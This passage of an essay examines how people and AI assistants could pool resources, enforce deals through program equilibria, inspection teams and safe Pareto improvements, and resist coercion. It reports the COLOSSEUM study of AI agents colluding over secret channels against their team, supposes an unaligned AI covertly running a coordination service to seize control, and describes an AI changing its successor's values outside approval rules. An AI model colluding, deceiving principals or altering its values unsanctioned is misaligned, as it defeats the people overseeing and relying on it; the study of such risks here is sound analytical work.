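The critical post's other suggestion is to allocate only nearby space now and leave more distant regions for later rounds. People could then correct mistakes between rounds, which a single lottery doesn't allow. A commenter replied that people could copy themselves to claim more in the next round. The post's author answered that all copies of one person could count as a single claimant. A rule like this would matter even more for AI systems, which are already easy to copy.

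All these plans assume that the strong will respect the shares of the weak. *On owning galaxies* finds it unimaginative to expect today's property rights to survive the arrival of superintelligence. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* considers how to make a share harder to take away. The most extreme version would give each citizen valuable equipment and a device for directing it, shutting it down or destroying it. Epoch AI acknowledges that this would be immensely risky if done badly. One reason is that the device that protects owners from theft would also let them threaten everyone who depends on the equipment.

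Distance makes enforcement harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that punishment after the fact won't work between stars, so each settled system would need its own unchallengeable authority to prevent violations. Forethought also notes that independent owners scattered across the galaxy would struggle to fund public goods such as joint research or defence, which governments now pay for through compulsory taxes. Even after dividing the proceeds equally, people would still need ways to act together.

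### When participants don't trust one another

Christiano expected his remedies to work if the participants broadly trust one another, but some of them might not deserve that trust. The commenter on *AI 2040* who doubted that many people would sell their tickets also objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. The reply was that people used to fight wars over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most alternatives. But that peace depends on each side tolerating what the other does at home, which would be hard if a neighbour planned to create billions of suffering minds.

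In the example with two groups, suppose the first group values its own resources linearly, and each unit the second group controls does h units of harm by the first group's standards. Staying apart is then worth 1 − h to the first group. Pooling with a fair lottery or equal division is worth 1.3 × (1 − h), because pooling makes both groups more powerful. The first group should therefore pool if h is below 1, but pooling on equal terms makes things worse for it if h is above 1.

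An unequal split might still work. If h is 2, the first group gains whenever it receives more than 1.4 of the 2.6 units. That leaves up to 1.2 for the second group, which is still more than it has alone. The two could therefore reach a deal even if one considers the other's plans terrible, as long as the other accepts less of the gain.

Awarding all control by lottery can do the same harm on average as dividing it equally. If one of a hundred groups would do something terrible with whatever it controls, a lottery gives that group a 1% chance of controlling everything, and a division gives it control of 1% for certain. But the other 99 groups can still restrain it after a division, whereas they can restrain a lottery winner only if the groups have set up a veto that the winner can't remove.

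A group may also gain by seeming dangerous. If a coalition makes concessions to members who promise not to do something awful, others will come up with awful plans to win concessions too. Ord describes a mild form of this, in which someone who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He argues that people would stop making such offers if the offers made things worse. But a threat is harder to ignore, because the victim suffers if the other side carries it out. Forethought thinks that threats may be quite hard to prevent, and that a future with unprevented threats could easily lose much of its value or be worse than nothing.

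A coalition could reward members only for what they contribute, never for what they refrain from doing. This removes the incentive to invent threats, but the coalition has to keep to the rule even when a threat is real. It also has to tell threats apart from honest moral trades, which often do reward people for refraining from something. Paul had eaten meat for years and saw no harm in it, so Victoria had little reason to suspect a trick, though she would have had more if he had started only recently.

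The trust condition needs to hold just within each coalition, because Taylor's theorem requires only separate coalitions that each match the AI. People can therefore choose partners they trust and leave out anyone whose plans they find intolerable. But the groups that nobody trusts would keep their own resources, and an unaligned AI might offer them better terms than other people did.

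## Agreements that assistants could negotiate and enforce

Pooling resources is easiest for groups that already trust one another. AI might also help people make deals with those they don't trust. It might find terms that both sides prefer to no deal and make sure that both sides keep to them, since good terms are of little use if nobody can enforce them.

Suppose countries A and B both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9, and that fighting would cost each $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A take over B unless the roll is ten. Each side would have the same chances as in a war and would save $1 trillion.

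But if nothing binds A to the result and it still expects to gain more than it loses from a war, A will attack when the die lands on ten. That raises B's overall chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%, so B won't agree to roll. B could instead surrender if A compensates it for giving up its 10% chance of avoiding conquest. Once A rules B, however, it can take the compensation back.

### Programs that read each other

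Software could enforce some agreements without a court. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

As in the earlier example, mutual cooperation is worth 3 points to each player and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If Alice and Bob both submit the program, the texts match and each gets 3. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither can do better by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

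Similar AI systems might cooperate because each predicts that the other will make the same choice. Tennenholtz's programs don't rely on this prediction because they can read each other's code, and they can act for people whose aims are completely opposed.

The method extends to any number of players. Each program plays its part in an agreed plan if all the programs match. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which every player gets at least that minimum.

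In the prisoner's dilemma the minimum is 1 point, so the programs could also sustain a deal in which Bob always cooperates and Alice cooperates half the time. Alice would average 4 points and Bob 1.5. The theorem shows that the players can enforce either this deal or the equal one, but they still have to bargain over which to choose. They could also fail to cooperate at all. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that programs are also in equilibrium here if they ignore their input and always play an ordinary equilibrium, such as mutual defection.

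Comparing texts is also fragile, because an agent written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. More robust programs base their choice on the other program's behavior. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Another cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies the result.

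The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5%, a chain of simulations ends after about 20 programs on average. With three players, however, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 more, so the number of simulations keeps growing.

Nobody can yet read a neural network this way, but AI assistants don't have to be readable if they only negotiate the terms. A short program that both sides can check, such as a smart contract, could hold deposits and pay them out.

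This works best for things that software controls, such as money or computing time. No program can hand over B's territory or stop A's army. A and B could each put down a deposit, but a $2 trillion deposit won't deter A from attacking after the die roll if the attack would gain it $3 trillion.

### Inspectors from every side

For armies and factories, the parties have to find out whether anyone is cheating. Arms treaties often founder on inspection, because an inspector who can find a hidden weapon may also learn how to attack the country that hid it. Shulman proposed a way around this for governments staffed by copied minds, and AI assistants could use it too. Every party to a treaty would contribute a copy to each inspection team, and the teams would work under strict conditions:

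- Each team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering.
- All the members can examine what the team's sensors record.
- Each member has its own way to alert the outside world, so the others can't suppress a report.
- Messages are short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them.
- The members regularly return to an earlier saved state and forget what they have seen.

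A team of AI inspectors that reports only "violation" or "no violation" once a day could reveal at most 365 bits of information a year through the content of its messages, about as much as 46 characters of ordinary computer text. Human inspectors can't be limited this way because they go home remembering what they saw, such as a missile base.

The inspected country might still control the team's building, power supply and surroundings, and it could show the sensors a staged scene. The team also can't inspect a factory it doesn't know about. Inspectors that forget each visit may miss a violation that only shows up over months, such as a slow decline in a uranium stockpile, unless the parties agree on a summary that the next team can read.

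Teams that work well create another danger. Shulman noted that a government could have one inspector for every resident. It could use them to stop people from developing weapons of mass destruction or to protect a liberal constitution, but also to create a permanent totalitarian state.

Some promises need much less surveillance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the other players can check afterwards by observing what happened. One example is disarmament, which the paper defines as a commitment not to take certain actions. If a country promises never to block a strait, other countries will notice when it does. But noticing is only useful if they can still respond, and a surprise attack may leave them unable to.

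### Making conflict less costly

Even if everybody keeps their promises, two sides may refuse a deal because each expects to do better without one. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to dare or swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. If they agree to toss a coin to decide who dares, each gets 3 on average. But if each driver expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 by daring and rejects the coin toss.

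Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, looked for agreements that would help regardless of what the two sides expect. A safe Pareto improvement changes the instructions people give their delegates so that nobody ends up worse off than under the original instructions, however the delegates would have played.

In their example, the countries of Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand the desert, and each delegate would send an army to back up a demand. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war. Under the improved instructions, neither country raises an army, but the delegates must treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as the war. With illustrative payoffs, for Aliceland first and then Bobbesia, the change looks like this:

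| What the delegates choose | Result with armies | Score the delegates use without armies | Real result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates' scores are the same with and without armies, so they should make the same choices. If they would have started a war, each country now gets 1 instead of −5. Otherwise nothing changes. The parliaments don't need to know how likely the war was or agree on who deserves the desert.

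The artificial score of −5 is needed because, if the delegates used the real results, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did. Both would then always demand it and get 1, so a country that would otherwise have won the desert outright would be worse off after the change.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if only the labels differ. The second assumption is plausible for assistants that follow their instructions exactly, but less certain for an assistant that knows there will be no war and suspects its principal wants it to be bolder.

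Each instruction also has to be conditional on the other country giving the same one, since a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a program equilibrium can make instructions conditional in this way. The countries would still need inspectors to check that neither is secretly raising an army.

Payments can create improvements where none existed. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds a third option for the second driver in the game of chicken, which is to concede, giving the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose this on their own, because swerving is always better for them.

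The drivers then agree to make symbolic moves and let the result decide what they really do and who pays whom. If the first driver symbolically dares and the second symbolically swerves, the second really concedes and receives 3 of the first driver's 8, so they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Similar rules for the other results move every payoff halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 4. Because all the payoffs move in the same proportion, the drivers have no reason to play differently.

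Outsiders can contribute too. In the version of chicken without the option to concede, the drivers' payoffs add up to −18 if both dare and 6 otherwise. The drivers could promise never to crash and instead pay 24 to the holder of a certain security if both symbolically dare. They would sell this security before playing. A buyer who thinks each driver will dare with probability 1/6 should be willing to pay up to 24/36, or two thirds of a unit, and the drivers keep that money whatever happens.

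This replaces destruction with a payment. That matters in a contest over shares of the future because a war between two human groups destroys resources that people could have used, while a payment to a third human group keeps resources under human control. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the buyer can't influence the game. But the buyer profits if the two sides clash, so an unaligned AI that bought such securities would have a reason to provoke conflict.

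The players also have to agree on which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size. Payments made improvements more common and larger. They also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because payments can move gains from one player to the other.

Negotiating programs could also correct a failure after it occurs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that calculate what their original strategies would do. If the result is wasteful, they replace it with one that is better for both sides, provided that both programs contain a suitable replacement rule. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two sides that simulate a war when talks fail and accept the simulated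 outcome instead of fighting.

The simulation would need accurate information about each side's strength, which both prefer to hide. A program that both sides can inspect and that deletes its inputs could help. A side that no longer fears a real war may also make greater demands. The Center therefore considers requiring each side to demand only what it would have demanded if the other had refused to take part. This is hard to check because it depends on a situation that didn't happen.

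### Commitments made too early

Binding promises can cause the conflicts they are meant to prevent. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. Even if they can read each other's code, verification may take so long that both lock in the demand before learning that they have made agreement impossible.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* observes that transparency may make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible. If Bob can prove that he will never accept less than 60%, Alice may do best to accept 40%. Each therefore has a reason to commit first.

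This race is especially difficult for people who are still working out what they value. An AI that wants only paperclips can decide immediately what it will accept. If Alice commits as quickly, she may make a commitment she later regrets, and if she waits, she may have to respond to commitments others have already made. She can reduce the danger by committing only to a procedure, such as making no final demand until both sides have exchanged offers, but the other side has to follow the same procedure.

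Assistants may not anticipate the problem. The Center plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. Its researchers say that, in their experience, current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even when given plenty of background material.

The Center also describes a defence against threats, though this defence could conflict with efforts to keep AI under control. An AI could give its successor a new goal, such as protecting some worthless object, and have it care about that goal slightly more than the original one. Anyone trying to extort the successor would then threaten the object. The successor would concede as much as before, but carrying out the threat would do little harm. A rule forbidding an AI to change its values without approval might block this defence in an emergency when no human could respond. But an AI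 that wanted to change its values for other reasons could use an exception to the rule.

### Finding terms that people accept

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests a system called the Habermas Machine. The system takes a small group's written opinions on a political question and drafts statements that the whole group might support. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts and uses those predictions to choose one. The members then criticise the chosen draft, and the system writes a revised version.

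The research involved 5,734 participants in Britain. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. The groups' views also tended to converge after the discussion, and a virtual citizens' assembly produced similar results.

The result is promising but modest. A 56% preference is only slightly better than even, and participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. They also had little to gain by exaggerating their views. If the statement had decided who got a house or an oilfield, each would have had a reason to mislead the machine.

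Later proposals involve real stakes. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, propose that AI agents negotiate licences for authors and artists whose work AI companies want to use. They count about 280 licensing deals by April 2026, including one between OpenAI and the publisher News Corp reportedly worth over $250 million. These deals have mostly left out individual creators. Nobody will spend $50 worth of time negotiating a $5 licence, but the deal becomes worthwhile if two assistants can negotiate it for a few cents.

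Savings like this could be large, because they would allow millions of deals that are now too small to be worth negotiating. Jurcys and Fenwick haven't tested their proposal, and they expect new problems, including collusion, if agents bargain at this scale. They propose adding legal rules, technical controls and an institution that supervises the whole market.

AI might also reduce losses from private information, but only where somebody can check the facts. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which limits what a buyer and a seller can achieve, assumes that each privately knows what the item is worth to them. A program that both sides had inspected could read a factory's accounts, calculate what a machine cost, use that figure to set a price and then delete it. The two sides could then make trades that the theorem rules out when the cost is secret. This wouldn't work for a value that nobody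 can check, such as how much a seller would miss her childhood home.

### One provider for everybody

Dai has suggested "coordination as a service", in which one provider's AI coordinates all its clients. If a hundred clients negotiated separately, there would be 4,950 possible pairs. With a common provider, each client needs only one connection, and the provider can look for plans that involve many clients at once. The clients keep their own values and agree only on how to divide the gains. This is one of the more direct answers to the unity objection, because the clients could share information and act together almost as copies do.

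But the service becomes more useful as more people join, so one provider could end up serving nearly everyone. That provider would know its clients' secrets and plans, and clients who left would lose access to everyone else who uses the service. If an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources secretly ran such a service for half of everyone else, it would direct just over half of the world's resources without winning any conflict.

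Clients could keep ownership of their assets and give the provider only narrow powers that expire. They could also insist on inspectors from every side and on common standards that let them switch to a rival provider. Competing providers would then have to coordinate, which would bring back some of the difficulties that the single provider removed.

The public has an interest in this too. A provider that coordinates all the cement companies could raise the price of cement, which its clients might welcome. Competition law exists partly to stop this kind of coordination.

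### Assistants that collude

Assistants that are good at making agreements could also make them against the people they serve. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how teams of AI agents behave when two members can talk in secret. The teams scheduled meetings, assigned software tasks or moved hospital patients and resources, and every agent was supposed to maximise the team's total reward. The researchers measured whether the secret channel brought the pair closer to their own best possible rewards than it brought the other agents to theirs. They also had another model rate the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

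| Change when two agents got a secret channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The pair gained an advantage over the others | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The collusion rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The count of 11 models is weak evidence for what the paper calls "unprompted collusion", an advantage that appeared without any instruction. The researchers counted any increase above zero, and 19 coin tosses produce 11 or more heads about a third of the time. The pair also had an extra way to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate its effect from that of secrecy. One sample message from an uninstructed pair shows ordinary teamwork, with an agent proposing that the two avoid choosing the same task.

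The models clearly could collude when told to, since 15 or more heads would come up by chance only about 1% of the time. Even then, agents often planned in their messages to collude but didn't follow through. When they did act in the hospital tests, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims much more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. Auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion significantly.

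These agents worked on one team, usually ran on the same model, and had no separate human principals. The experiment shows that instructions can turn agents against a common task. It is still unknown whether assistants for Alice and Bob would betray both of them.

Governments have long experience fighting human cartels. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) group the methods governments use into five kinds and suggest how each might apply to AI agents.

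| Method | Use against human cartels | Possible use with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans, prison | Lower rewards, loss of tools or market access |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first to confess | Rewards for agents that report a scheme |
| Monitoring and auditing | Screening of bids and prices | Message logs, random audits |
| Market design | Sealed bids, help for new entrants | Limited messages, a mix of different models |
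| Governance | Outside monitors, staff rotation | Independent oversight, rotation, human shutdown |

Some of these methods have worked in simulations. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high. Penalizing the programs for charging above the market average sharply reduced collusion, which approached zero as the penalty grew. Idowu and colleagues also cite Keppo and colleagues, who found less collusion when agents were more numerous and more varied. This is a reason not to run everybody's assistant on one shared model.

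Punishing an AI agent is harder than punishing a company. A developer can alter a banned model by 1% and release it under a new name. Agents trained on similar data may also make the same choices without any agreement, so investigators can't always tell whether they colluded.

A more basic weakness of leniency is that it is least effective against the most dangerous collusion, in which assistants secretly share a goal. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for running a cartel, but MAN, which had revealed it, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Such an offer works because each company cares about its own money. Assistants that shared a goal would have no reason to confess, since a reward for one at the others' expense would be worth nothing to it.

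Measures against collusion can also obstruct useful agreements. Idowu and colleagues suggest limiting messages, delaying information about what others have done and changing agents' identities. Program equilibrium needs almost the opposite, because each program must have exact information about what the other will do. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the contracts and keep negotiation logs that the principals' auditors can read. Assistants could then bind their principals in public but would find it harder to make private promises to each other.

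### Costs that would remain

If all these tools worked, people would still have to decide who gets what. Programs can enforce an unequal deal as easily as an equal one, and safe Pareto improvements don't settle which improvement to choose. Some people will hold out for more even if every assistant is honest, whereas copies of an AI that share one goal have no reason to.

Some promises would remain unenforceable because nobody could check whether they were kept. Universities can agree to reward researchers for publishing papers, which anyone can count, but they can't easily enforce an agreement to reward the most important work. A very capable AI might judge importance better than people can, but the universities would have to accept its judgement, and those it rated poorly would have a reason to dispute it.

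People would also have to spend time telling their assistants what they want. Interviews longer than those in Anthropic's office market would prevent some mistakes, and important decisions would need more than an interview. Instructing and checking assistants for one hour of a forty-hour week would take 2.5% of people's working time. An unaligned AI has no principal to consult, though it may have to check that its copies' goals haven't drifted.

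People lose flexibility when they bind themselves, and this is the drawback that better technology is least able to remove. Alice and Bob can include review dates or a way to leave, but each exit makes the commitment less valuable to the other side.
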